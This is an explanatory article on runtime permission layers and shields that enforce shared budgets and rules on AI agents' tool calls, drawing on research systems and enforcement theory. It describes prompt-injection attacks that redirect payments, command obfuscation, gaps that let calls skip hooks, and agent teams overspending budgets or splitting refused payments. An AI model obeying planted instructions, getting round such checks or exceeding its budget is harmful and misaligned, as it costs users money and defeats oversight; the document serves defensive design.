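# Runtime shields and permission checks for AI agents that share budgets, credentials and other limited resources

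## Tool calls, runtime checks and shared limits

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act on the world, for example by searching the web, editing files, sending mail or paying invoices. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a structured request to run an outside function, such as a payment or a shell command. This request is a tool call, and the surrounding program that receives and executes it is the runtime. Other software can inspect a tool call before the runtime executes it. A permission layer is the part of the runtime that allows, denies or escalates tool calls according to written rules. A shield is a check that uses a model of the system to block any action that would make a violation unavoidable.

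Some rules apply to a single call, such as "no payments to unknown accounts". Others, called shared limits, cap what several calls use together, such as a monthly budget, the requests per minute on one API key, or a lock that only one process can hold. Agents working at the same time can violate a shared limit even if a correct check approved each of their calls, and this causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

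### The path of one tool call

Suppose an agent that does the purchasing for an office is about to order a $60 keyboard. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the steps for Claude, the company's family of models. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a schema for its inputs. The model's response includes a stop reason that signals tool use and one or more tool-use blocks. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each block holds an identifier, the name of the tool and an object with the arguments. Here the tool might be an ordering function, and the arguments an item number and an amount of 60. The application extracts the arguments, contacts the vendor, and includes the vendor's reply in its next request to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a different stop reason.

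A response can contain several tool calls, so even a single agent can have several pending at once. Anthropic's own servers run the calls for web search, page fetching and code execution, often several in a row. These calls usually finish before the application receives the response, so a check inside the application comes too late. The application can still choose whether to enable these tools.

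### Where a check can stand

The earliest place to check a tool call is the agent framework, the code that runs the agent's loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users register small programs called hooks. One kind of hook runs after the model has produced the arguments and before the tool starts. It receives the call as the model wrote it, so a rule about "orders above $50" is easy to write. But the call may not show everything the tool will do. If the call is a shell command that launches a script, the hook receives the command but no information about which files and network addresses the script will access.

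A gateway sits further along, on the network path between agents and tools. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one in its AgentCore service. It checks each request that passes through it against a set of policies before the agent can use the tool. AWS says the policies can set conditions on the user's identity and role, the permissions in the login token, and input parameters such as amounts and regions. The policies are written in Cedar, a language that AWS says it designed to be readable by people and analyzable by automated reasoning. One gateway can serve many agents built on different frameworks, which makes it an obvious candidate for keeping a common count of what they use.

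The vendor's service also checks the order. It has the best record of its own state, such as whether the keyboard is in stock and the account is in good standing, but often the least information about what the user wanted. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail, so the mail service can validate it correctly and still deliver to Bob.

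The final option is to place checks in the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a mediator for system calls, the requests a running program makes to the kernel to open a file or a network connection. It can block one malicious step hidden inside a tool's execution and let the harmless steps proceed. *Kairos* (2026) similarly monitors the host's input and output. Checks at this level cover much more of what a tool does, but it is harder to tell what an action means, since a connection to some address does not look like "buying a keyboard". When *AgentBouncer*'s fixed profile has no rule for a request, it uses a language model to judge whether the request is necessary and safe, based on the task and the tool call that led to it. Where to place checks is therefore a tradeoff between knowing what a call means and catching everything it does, and a serious deployment would probably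 benefit from checks at more than one level.

### Why the check sits outside the model

One weakness of simply writing "never spend more than $100" into the model's instructions is that the model receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a crafted email expose sensitive data without any click by the user.

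A check outside the model can store its rules where text that the model reads cannot change them. In the design of *Agenra* (2026), for example, the application installs the rules, and tool responses cannot rewrite them.

Instructions also fail without any attacker. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) a task on which they could run 20 commands in total. The team overspent in all five runs of the task, using about three times the budget. When the agents could see the live count, they still overspent in four runs out of five. When the runtime held the count and refused the twenty-first command, the overspending stopped. Five runs of one task are too few to show how often teams in general overspend, but the result for the hard stop hardly depends on sample size, because the runtime enforces the limit directly. Heng also found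 that average progress on the task did not fall under the hard stop, though the small sample makes that finding less certain.

### What the check receives and what it returns

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) converts every pending action into a common record before checking it. The record has nine fields: the session, the agent, the channel (such as a screen interface or an API), the type of action, its target, its payload, the payload's source, further policy context, and the time. Most designs use some subset of this information, essentially the tool, its arguments, the caller's identity and the history. The caller's identity can be more specific than the user. When a Claude Code subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) calls a tool, the hook's input includes the subagent's own identifier and type, according to Anthropic.

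Some violations do not appear in any single call. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the result in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to an outside customer. Each step is ordinary on its own, so a check has grounds to stop the third only if it has a record of the first. OpenAgentFlow builds this record from what its own instrumented tools return, not from what the agents report about themselves, so the record covers only the places where the designers put instruments.

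The checks in Chen and colleagues' design can give four typical answers: allow, deny, rewrite, or escalate to further review. Claude Code's hooks can allow, deny, or defer a call, or ask the user, and they can change the arguments before the tool runs. If several hooks disagree, denial takes precedence, then deferral, then asking the user. If a hook returns nothing, it has not approved the call, which then goes through the normal permission procedure.

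*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the options of deflecting a call and rolling it back. It also separates mediation from enforcement. A mediator should be present at every point, even if it intervenes at very few, because later decisions draw on the full trace. Rollback has a narrow range, however, because an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible at the moment of sending, as *Kairos* points out. A change to a local file can wait in a staging area while the monitor decides, but the monitor must decide on an email or a payment before it is sent. The monitor must also tell the agent about a refusal, or the agent may carry on as though the effect had happened.

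### Complete mediation

Every guarantee in this field depends on complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For agents, this means in practice that a guarantee covers only the calls that go through the check. Chen and colleagues, for example, make no claim about actions that bypass their system's instrumented tools and controllers.

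The ways around a check are often mundane. Anthropic documents several for Claude Code's hooks:

- If a user refers to a file with an @ sign in the prompt, the program by default inserts the file's contents without any tool call, so a hook on file reading never runs.
- A hook that matches only the Bash shell never runs on a Windows machine where PowerShell is the only shell tool.
- If a hook depends on a tool server and that server is not connected, the hook reports an error and execution continues.

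Anthropic also describes the filter that matches hooks to particular shell commands as best-effort, and recommends the product's permission system for enforcing any hard allow or deny rule.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes ways to ensure that every effect goes through the gate, from weakest to strongest. A developer can place the gate at the single point where the framework invokes tools. A static analysis program can then search the code for direct calls that bypass the gate, though it misses calls assembled at runtime and anything inside third-party libraries. Finally, the operating system's kernel can refuse every network connection from the tool's process except those to the gate. The paper also addresses the objection that a proof about such a gate seems to show only that a gate which enforces certain rules enforces those rules. It answers that the proof assumes every effect goes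 through the gate, and that engineering, not proof, has to make this true. This seems right, and it means that a system with a machine-checked proof can still be installed in a way that lets some effects bypass the gate.

Even a gate that every tool call must pass through depends on things outside it. *Agenra* describes a formally verified core that deducts quota and approvals before a tool runs, and lists what must still be trusted: the code that translates calls for the core, the declarations about sources, the behavior of the external tools, and the human reviewers. The monitor can confirm that an approval exists, but not that the reviewer judged well. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that a system that remembers an earlier authority check to save time must update the remembered result when the authority changes. The literature on agents treats acting on an outdated result as stale authorization.

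### Four kinds of shared limit

Shared limits differ in what happens to the capacity after a call has used it.

A consumable limit applies to resources such as money or tokens (the units of text by which providers bill). When one call spends some of the resource, less is left for the others. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) states that in a distributed system, spending a unit in one part of the network removes an option in another, even if the two parts cannot communicate at that moment.

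Renewable limits, such as a cap on requests per minute, refill over time. OpenAI's *Rate limits* defines these caps for organizations and projects, not for individual users, and some model families have a shared cap. One employee's agent can therefore use up requests that another employee's agent needs, even though neither agent has any record of the other.

An exclusive limit applies to a resource that only one agent can hold, such as a write lock on a file or the last seat on a flight. The hard part is deciding who gets the resource and when it becomes free. An agent that crashes while holding a lock can block everyone else.

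Unlike the other limits, cumulative exposure can't be read from an invoice, so somebody has to estimate it. It is the total of what could go wrong, such as the possible loss across all open trades, or of what has already leaked, such as the facts about one customer that various agents have passed to the same outside company. An allowance for disclosure also does not refill after it is used. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access cannot recall information from a recipient who already has it.

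Some real limits don't fit a single kind. OpenAI counts a batch job's tokens against a queue limit until the job completes, so each pending job in effect locks a share of the limit equal to its token count. OpenAI also sets a monthly usage limit for each organization, which is consumable within the month and renewable across months.

### How a limit gets broken

The simplest cause of overspending is a model error, such as ordering ten keyboards instead of one. A check on that single call can often catch the error because the excessive quantity appears in the arguments. Planted instructions are harder to catch, because an attacker who knows the threshold can steer the agent into making many small purchases that each look routine.

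Retries cause another problem. If the vendor's reply times out, the purchase may already have gone through, and repeating the call may buy a second keyboard. Conventional software handles this by sending the same identifier with each attempt, so that the service can recognize a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may respond to the timeout by making a new plan, in which it changes the arguments, splits the order, or switches to another tool. The second attempt then no longer matches the first, so the service can't recognize it as a duplicate.

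Agents acting concurrently can exceed a shared limit even when nothing malfunctions. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent authorized to buy one item delegates the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both can stay within their own limits and still buy two items between them.

The same problem arises in a smaller case, where an office has $100 left in its budget and two agents each want to order a $60 keyboard. The permission layer allows any payment that does not exceed the remaining budget. Both calls arrive before either payment has gone through, so the layer compares $60 with $100 each time and allows both orders, and the office spends $120. This happens even though the rule is sensible, the layer checked both calls, and neither agent did anything wrong. What would the layer have had to record, and when, to handle the second call differently? And how much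 harmless work would it then refuse, given that the first payment might fail, or come to $35 after a discount?

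## Permission layers and the rules they apply

In the two-keyboard example, the permission layer could compare each order with the remaining budget only because another component supplied that figure. Many permission layers have no such figure because their rules use only the tool's name and arguments. Others also use the source of an argument's value or the earlier calls, and some keep a count. These differences determine which attacks a layer can stop and whether it can enforce a shared limit.

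### The decision function

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, write a permission layer's decision as a function with four inputs:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

The state is what the runtime has on record at that moment, such as the permission mode the user selected. The policy is a list of rules. Each rule has an outcome and three conditions, on the tool's name, the arguments and the state, and it applies only if all three conditions hold. For example, an office could write a rule that denies payments above $50 outside working hours.

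A permission check should always give the same answer for the same inputs, however persuasively the model made the case for the call. But the model still writes the call's arguments. Jin and colleagues give the example of a support agent that may reply to a customer only if the reply has a confidence score of at least 0.9. In their formula, the score is one of the tool's arguments, so the model that the rule is supposed to restrain also supplies the score. An attacker who can change the reply can presumably raise the score too.

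The answer "ask" requires someone to be available. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that suspends the agent completely while a reviewer decides, with a five-minute limit. Jin and colleagues expect the host application to decide in advance which tools are available to agents that run unattended on a schedule. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) adds a fourth answer, "warn", which lets the call run.

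### Which rule wins

Several rules often apply to one call, so a layer needs an order of precedence. Suppose the office's purchasing agent has a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount, and it calls pay(Keyboard Co, 60). Agentao would check this call in the following order:

1. **Hard denials.** The layer refuses certain unsafe actions whatever the other rules allow. It also refuses any call that changes something if the user has selected read-only mode. The payment passes, because the office has not selected that mode.
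2. **Task restrictions.** The person who started the task added "no payments above $200 during this run". The payment passes again. Rules at this level can only deny, so a generous rule further down cannot cancel them.
3. **User and host rules.** The office has a rule to ask before any payment above $50. The rule applies, so the layer asks a person and looks no further.
4. **Defaults.** If no office rule had applied, the layer would have used the presets of the current mode and then the tool's own setting, which either requires confirmation or doesn't.

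Sequence matters most among the office's own rules, because Agentao checks them from the top and stops at the first one that applies. If someone had placed "allow payments to known vendors" above the $50 rule, the purchase would have gone through without a question. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by sorting the rules for each tool so that all prohibitions come before all permissions.

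The two systems also differ when no rule applies to a call. Progent blocks it, while Agentao rejects malformed calls and unknown tools but allows a known tool unless someone marked it as needing confirmation. Blocking by default is more annoying, but a forgotten rule then stalls a task instead of allowing an unwanted payment.

Precedence is harder to decide when several parties write the rules. Progent lets an organization, a developer and a user each supply a standing policy, ranked by authority, with the policy for the current task below them. A prohibition in a higher policy overrides anything in the lower ones, but so does an explicit permission. If the organization has written "allow pay", Progent never checks a stricter cap in the task's policy. Agentao's arrangement seems better for spending limits, because the task's restrictions come first and can only tighten the rules that follow.

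### Rules about the tool

The simplest rule for the payment tool reads only its name:

`allow pay`

A credential scope does the same job at the vendor's or bank's end, where the agent's token carries a general permission to make payments. Rules like this take little effort to apply and work well for agents that should never pay anybody. Jin and colleagues let the host hide a tool from the model entirely, but the permission check remains the actual boundary.

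A rule that allows tools by name is too coarse for an agent that needs to make payments. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) point out in *ToolFence* that once a layer has allowed a money-sending tool by name, the model can supply any recipient.

A short list of tools can still include the wrong ones. Zhou and Zhang consider an agent that has to write a report from approved records. It could process them locally, or retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If the agent proposes the outside service, even the smallest set of permissions for that plan allows a disclosure that the task doesn't require. They recommend that the agent look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions before requesting more.

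### Conditions on the arguments

The next kind of rule also reads the values in the call. In a notation close to Progent's, the office could write:

`allow pay when recipient in ["Keyboard Co", "Paper Co"] and amount <= 100`

Progent's conditions can compare numbers, test membership in a list, match text patterns and combine these with "and", "or" and "not". They refer only to the arguments of the current call, so a rule can cap each payment at $100 but cannot cap the total across payments. Zhou and Zhang describe AgentSpec, another system in this group, as using rules triggered by particular events. They note that such rules are limited by what the system can observe and by how faithfully someone translated the original requirement into a check.

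The right rules depend on the task, so in Progent a language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The model can propose changes as the agent works. For example, a request to carry out a to-do list may turn out to need a messaging tool that nobody could have predicted from the request. A solver (a program that decides logical questions about the rules) compares the old and new policies. Progent applies the change automatically if the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed. Any other change needs approval. A planted instruction can therefore lead the model to propose permission to email a stranger, but that permission can't take effect without approval.

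Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. With Progent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents performed their ordinary tasks about as well as before.

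These runs assumed a careless user who approved every expansion, so the approval step blocked nothing and the improvement came from the policies that the model wrote. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced attacks to 2.5%. A stricter approver would add protection for fairly little extra work, since only 6% of policy updates there required approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on hand-written policies, which are easy to get wrong, and that a malicious tool result could cause the update mechanism to relax its limits. The solver's comparison largely addresses the second objection, provided the approver refuses bad requests. Progent also leaves some attacks out of scope. For example, if an attacker persuades the agent to prefer one of an approved vendor's keyboards over another, the payment still satisfies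 every rule.

When Progent refuses a call, its default message encourages the agent to "try other tools or arguments". This helps with most tasks, but it is risky for a spending limit, because an agent that could not pay $120 at once may make two payments of $60. Agentao's message tells the model not to pursue the refused action by other means. In principle, Progent could lower the cap to $40 after a $60 payment, and the solver would accept this as a narrowing. But nothing forces the model to propose the change, so the limit would depend on the model doing so reliably.

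Other layers search the arguments for general signs of an attack. AEGIS extracts all the text from a call, including text in nested structures, and compares it with 22 patterns for threats such as database attacks and access to password files. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that Yuan and colleagues assembled from known techniques. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack. The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond.

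Attackers can disguise text, however. Yang's example is a shell command that stores the name of the deletion program in a variable and then runs the variable. AgentTrust undoes nine kinds of disguise before it applies its 170 rules. It gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang wrote for it, with a typical delay of a few milliseconds. It reached 96.7% on 630 further scenarios, but only after Yang patched the rules, so this figure does not show how it would handle new attacks.

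*NEXUS* (2026) combines nine fixed rules with an inspector that searches the arguments for credentials, sensitive paths and suspicious addresses. Adding the inspector raised the F1 score for sensitive data access, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.273 to 1.000. But searches of this kind do little to protect the office's payments, because a $60 payment to the wrong account contains no suspicious text.

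### Where a value came from

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the $60 on a particular invoice, and a planted email tells it to use a different account. The tool is right and so is the amount. If the office can't list every legitimate recipient in advance, a condition on the value alone won't catch the switch. A rule can instead specify the source of each value:

`pay: recipient from the named invoice; amount from the user's request; one use`

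ToolFence uses rules like this. Before the task begins, a language model writes them from only the user's request and a trusted description of the tools. Each sensitive argument must match a value in the request or another trusted record, or appear in the output of a specified tool during the current session. A program without a language model then checks each call. It blocks the payment if the agent hasn't yet read the invoice or if the recipient doesn't match the invoice, as with the account from the email. A payment based on a forged invoice would still pass, because the rule treats the invoice as the proper source.

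When a task needs a tool that the initial rules left out, ToolFence sends the proposed call to a separate language model for review. If the model approves the call, the fixed check examines it again. ToolFence stores the general form of an approved rule for later sessions, without the recipient or amount. In one experiment, storing these rules halved the number of reviews.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. The results for agents running on the model Qwen3-max were as follows:

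| Benchmark | Main kind of attack | Successful attacks, without → with ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions planted in data | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB | Planted instructions and false memories | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks that unfold over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

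Success on ordinary tasks falls slightly, by about one to four percentage points. Attacks that unfold over many steps remain a serious problem, as nearly three in ten still succeed. On the runs that Li and colleagues timed, agents with ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent. Agents with CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks the origin of all data through a special interpreter, took 12.95 times as long. CaMeL also reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but its agents completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks.

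The zero on AgentDojo may not be due to the rules about sources. Of the attack cases that Li and colleagues used there, 524 require the agent to switch to a different tool, and only 85 change an argument within the right tool. A well-chosen allowlist could stop many of the 524. The figures also don't show whether ToolFence is better than Progent, because the two teams used different models and attacks on their undefended agents succeeded at very different rates (21.2% and 39.9%).

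*ChainCaps* (2026) attaches permissions to the data itself. When a tool combines several values, the result keeps only the permissions that all of them had and that the tool passes on. The rule for the payment tool would be:

`allow pay if every value behind its arguments may still reach a payment`

If a document isn't allowed to influence payments, an account number copied from it isn't either, even if the agent first summarizes or reformats the document. A model's output can depend on anything in its context, so ChainCaps conservatively gives any value that comes out of the context the same permissions as the context. One restricted document could therefore block later, unrelated payments.

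### Patterns over earlier calls

Some payments are suspicious only because of what happened before them. An agent may have good reason to update a vendor's bank details, and good reason to pay a vendor, but doing one right after the other is a classic route to fraud. A rule against this needs a record of earlier calls:

```
deny(Payment) :-
    pays(Payment, Recipient),
    changes_bank_details(Earlier, Recipient),
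    before(Earlier, Payment).
```

The rule denies a payment if an earlier call changed the recipient's bank details. Its notation follows *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026), which uses answer set programming, where a solver works out what follows from a set of facts and rules. Zhou and Zhang describe a related design by Palumbo and colleagues that applies rules written in the logic language Datalog to a graph of events. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents SEAgent, which builds a graph of how information flows between the agents and tools in use. When a new call completes a forbidden pattern in the graph, SEAgent blocks the call or raises a warning. AgentTrust has a simpler version that checks for seven fixed sequences, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and then uploading it.

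Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian's runtime rules on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. In one of the harmful cases, the agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, so private data can end up in an outside service even though both tools are legitimate. ToolGuardian, an ordinary Python program with the same policy, and a language model that received the policy as instructions each decided all 20 scenarios correctly. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations from the Python version, it still decided all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but allowed 4 harmful workflows.

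This suggests that the choice of rule language matters less than having a rule about the combination. The perfect scores are weak evidence because, as Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge, they designed the scenarios together with the rules. The methods did differ in how much computation they needed. The logic solver took negligible time, while the language model used about 2,700 input tokens and nearly 600 output tokens per decision.

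Rules that depend on earlier calls also need accurate facts about what each tool does. Ravindran and Deochake collected these facts from the tools' descriptions, system calls and trial runs. ToolGuardian used this evidence to classify 16 tools, half of them malicious, before any went into use, and got 88% right. Adding an analysis of the source code lowered the figure to 81%. The analysis found powerful functions in harmless tools, such as the ability to run other programs, and ToolGuardian rejected two of these tools. A team that adopts such a system will probably spend much of its effort on exceptions for legitimate tools.

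### Who keeps the running total

None of the payment rules above can enforce a $100 budget across several payments. For that, a rule has to read a running total, and some component has to keep the total correct. Existing layers vary a lot in what they provide:

| Layer | Running record available to its rules | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore, with Cedar policies | No total among the inputs that AWS lists | The customer would have to supply one |
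| Claude Code hooks | No spending total in the call that the hook receives | The author of the hook |
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | None | Nobody |
| Agentao (Jin and colleagues) | Any runtime state that a rule's condition names | The runtime or its host |
| AEGIS (Yuan and colleagues) | Requests per minute for each agent | The gateway |
| AgentTrust (Yang) | Actions in the current session | AgentTrust, in memory |
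| ToolFence (Li and colleagues) | Uses of each permission within a task | The monitor's ledger |

The two commercial products in the table leave the most work to the customer. In AWS's gateway, a rule about the remaining budget needs an outside source for that figure. Customers can write a Claude Code hook that reads and updates a file of past spending, but they then also have to handle failed payments and cases where two hooks open the file at the same time.

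A permission layer's built-in count may not match the limit on a shared resource. AEGIS limits each agent to 100 requests per minute, so ten agents can send 1,000 per minute between them, even if they all use one API key with a lower limit. AgentTrust's record covers a single session, so a sequence of calls spread over two sessions would not match its patterns. ToolFence counts how often the agent uses a permission, not how much money the agent spends, and it exempts permissions marked as reusable. It can guarantee that the agent pays an invoice only once, but it can't enforce the office's monthly budget, which many separate tasks draw on.

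When a layer reads the total matters as much as the total itself. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system keeps a session's history and budgets and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system admits calls one at a time. Agentao's published procedure does not meet this condition. When a model's response contains several tool calls, Agentao decides whether to approve each of them, then executes the approved ones, and only then updates the state. It runs calls to the same tool one after another, but only after it has made all of these decisions.

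If the office wrote a rule comparing each payment with the remaining $100, and one agent requested two $60 keyboards in a single response, Agentao would check both payments against the full $100 and allow them. ToolFence, by contrast, would enforce its own limit by checking the count and reserving one use in a single step before the call runs.

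## Which rules a runtime check can enforce, and how the rules are proved

Suppose the office adds two rules for its purchasing agent: "never spend more than $100" and "the vendor eventually confirms every payment". A permission layer with a correct running total can enforce the spending cap because it can check whether a payment would break the cap before approving it. No permission layer can check in advance whether the vendor will confirm, so if payments are irreversible, it can enforce the confirmation rule only by also refusing payments that would have complied.

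### Rules that a monitor can enforce by blocking

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) characterizes the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a system run. Schneider's monitor examines actions one at a time and halts the program just before an action that would break the policy. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules for which any violation can be detected after a finite number of actions.

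To state this exactly, write a complete run as an infinite sequence of actions x₁x₂x₃… and a policy as the set P of permitted runs. P is a safety property if:

for every run x outside P, there is some n such that no continuation of x₁…xₙ is in P

The spending cap meets this definition because once the office has bought two $60 keyboards, it has overspent, and no later event changes that. The confirmation rule does not meet it. If a payment has no confirmation yet, one might still arrive later, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

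Rules about earlier calls, such as "no payment to a vendor whose bank details the agent has changed", are also safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) give history-based access control as an example of a safety property. Schneider's framework does not cover rules that depend on several runs together, because his monitor checks each run separately. One example is a rule about what an outsider could infer by comparing many of the agent's emails.

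### Holding actions back

Halting the whole program is crude, so later researchers gave monitors more options. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) explains that a suppression automaton drops an offending action and lets the program continue, while an insertion automaton performs extra actions for the program. An edit automaton can do both, so it can withhold an action and release it later.

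In theory, the edit automaton can enforce the confirmation rule by withholding each payment until a confirmation appears, then releasing the two together. Edit automata can enforce many rules of this type, called infinite renewal properties, in which a valid run keeps returning to a point where everything so far obeys the rule. Real editors have limited memory, however. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the rules that a finite-state machine can recognize.

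Withholding doesn't work if the vendor can confirm a payment only after receiving it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a check on irreversible actions can't enforce the confirmation rule. The proof applies to a gate that must decide on each action before it takes effect and can't retract it afterwards. The gate should be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change any run that follows the rule.

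Suppose the agent proposes a payment. If a confirmation follows, the run complies with the rule, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment. If the confirmation never comes, the money has already gone and the gate has allowed a violation, so it is not sound. Replacing the payment with a different action would alter a run that might have complied, and replacing it with an equivalent payment leaves the same problem.

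*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) sorts actions into four groups: those a monitor can insert or block, those it can only insert, those it can only block, and those it can only observe. The vendor's confirmation belongs to the last group. Adding a deadline, such as "within one day", makes a violation detectable after a finite time, but the gate still can't make the vendor reply or prevent the deadline from passing.

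The office can often get most of what it wants from a rule about actions it controls. If "confirmed" means an employee's approval, the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" is a safety property. If it means a receipt from the vendor, the office can use "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". That rule doesn't guarantee a receipt, but it limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment.

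### What the gate has to remember

A gate can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognize a violation. Ray's gate has a finite set of states and a fixed number of slots for values such as an account name. It also has a counter for each key, such as each recipient, and can have a fixed set of global counters. The gate can also use the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the proposed action and the history, such as "is this recipient approved?". Ray's oracle theorem assumes that these answers are always correct.

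Under that assumption, the theorem states that a deterministic gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently exactly when:

- the policy permits at least one run,
- the policy is a safety property, and
- the gate's memory and questions are enough to recognize whether the actions so far still have a permitted continuation.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate, which tracks the actions that have taken effect and blocks any action that would leave no permitted continuation. The other direction generalizes the argument about confirmations. If a policy is not a safety property, some infinite run is forbidden even though each of its finite beginnings could still be continued in a permitted way. A transparent gate must allow every step of that run, so it allows the whole run.

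Ray also shows that rewriting calls does not let a gate enforce more policies, although it can reduce the harmless work the gate refuses. Making random decisions does not let a gate enforce anything beyond safety properties either. When a gate asks a person, the theorem applies only if that person always returns a safe answer.

Ray illustrates the theorem's limits with an assistant that sends email and transfers money. The theorem covers the assistant's cap on daily transfers to each recipient and a rule against sending anything after the user revokes access. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients depends on a judge, meaning a language model or classifier that decides whether a text contains such information. Judges make mistakes, so Ray gives separate statistical theorems for them.

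The theorem also assumes that the gate settles each proposal before it considers the next. The runtime in the keyboard example violates this assumption because it compared both $60 orders with the same $100.

### Analyzing a rule before anyone uses it

Before installing a rule, the office might want to know whether the rule can ever deny a call. A spending cap with a misspelled tool name, for example, would never deny one. To answer this in general, a program has to reason about every possible sequence of calls, which is much harder than checking one call at a time.

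Ray proves that a program can always answer the question for a useful class of rules. The main conditions are:

- Counters only go up.
- Each comparison involves one counter, possibly with the current call's amount added, and a fixed number. A rule never compares two counters.
- A call that names a key, such as a recipient, reads and changes only that key's counters. A fixed set of global counters can exist alongside them.
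- The parts of the policy work independently, so a condition in one part never refers to the state of another.

This class includes spending caps for each recipient, fixed global quotas and rate limits. It also includes daily limits if a trusted clock attaches the date to each payment, because each pair of recipient and date then has its own counter and no counter has to be reset.

Two simplifications make the analysis possible. First, it can treat every total above the cap as a single value, because a total that exceeds the cap can't come back down. With a cap of $100, for example, totals of $101 and $5,000 are equivalent. Second, the analysis needs to follow only one recipient, because recipients don't affect one another and any recipient that can exceed the cap can also do so when considered alone. Ray shows that the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve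 with memory that grows polynomially with input size. The running time may still grow exponentially.

Whether a rule can ever fire becomes undecidable if a policy can use two global counters that go down as well as up and can test whether each is zero. This means that no program can answer correctly for every such policy. Ray proves this with Minsky machines, simple computers with two unbounded counters. Their instructions either add one to a counter, or check whether a counter is zero and subtract one if it isn't. No program can determine in general whether such a machine will halt. Ray constructs a policy that carries out one instruction each time the agent acts, and he makes the halt instruction the policy's violation. The rule can fire exactly when the machine halts, so a program that could always tell whether a rule can fire could also solve the halting problem.

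Refunds make a running total go down, so a budget with refunds falls outside the class that Ray proves analyzable. That alone doesn't make it undecidable, because the Minsky construction needs counters without an upper limit. If the office caps net spending at $100 and counts in cents, the total can take only 10,001 values before a violation, and a program can in principle search all of them, even with refunds. By contrast, two prepaid accounts that people can top up without limit, with rules that depend on whether each is empty, would provide what Ray's construction needs.

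Keeping two totals that only go up, one for payments and one for refunds, may not solve the office's problem, because the rule would have to compare them. Ray points out that such comparisons can restore the power of counters that go down. A simpler option is to ignore refunds until the next budget period. This keeps the rule in the analyzable class, but after returning a $60 keyboard the agent could spend only $40 for the rest of the month.

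These limits affect advance analysis but not enforcement. The gate only has to update its counters and check the next call, even when nobody can determine whether a rule will ever fire.

### Four separate claims

A team that wants a proof about its own permission layer has to establish four different claims:

- **Consistent rules:** the rules have no unintended conflicts or gaps.
- **A correct checker:** the checker decides every call as the rules require.
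- **Accurate tool models:** each tool has only the effects that its declaration lists.
- **Complete mediation:** every effect goes through the checker.

A proof of one claim about a system is no evidence for other claims about it. For example, a checker proved to apply its rules correctly will still apply a rule that contains a typo.

### Conflicts and gaps in the rules

Teams can often check for conflicts and gaps with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions on numbers, text and other data. Suppose the office has these two rules:

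```
allow pay when amount <= 100
deny pay when amount > 50 and hour >= 18
```

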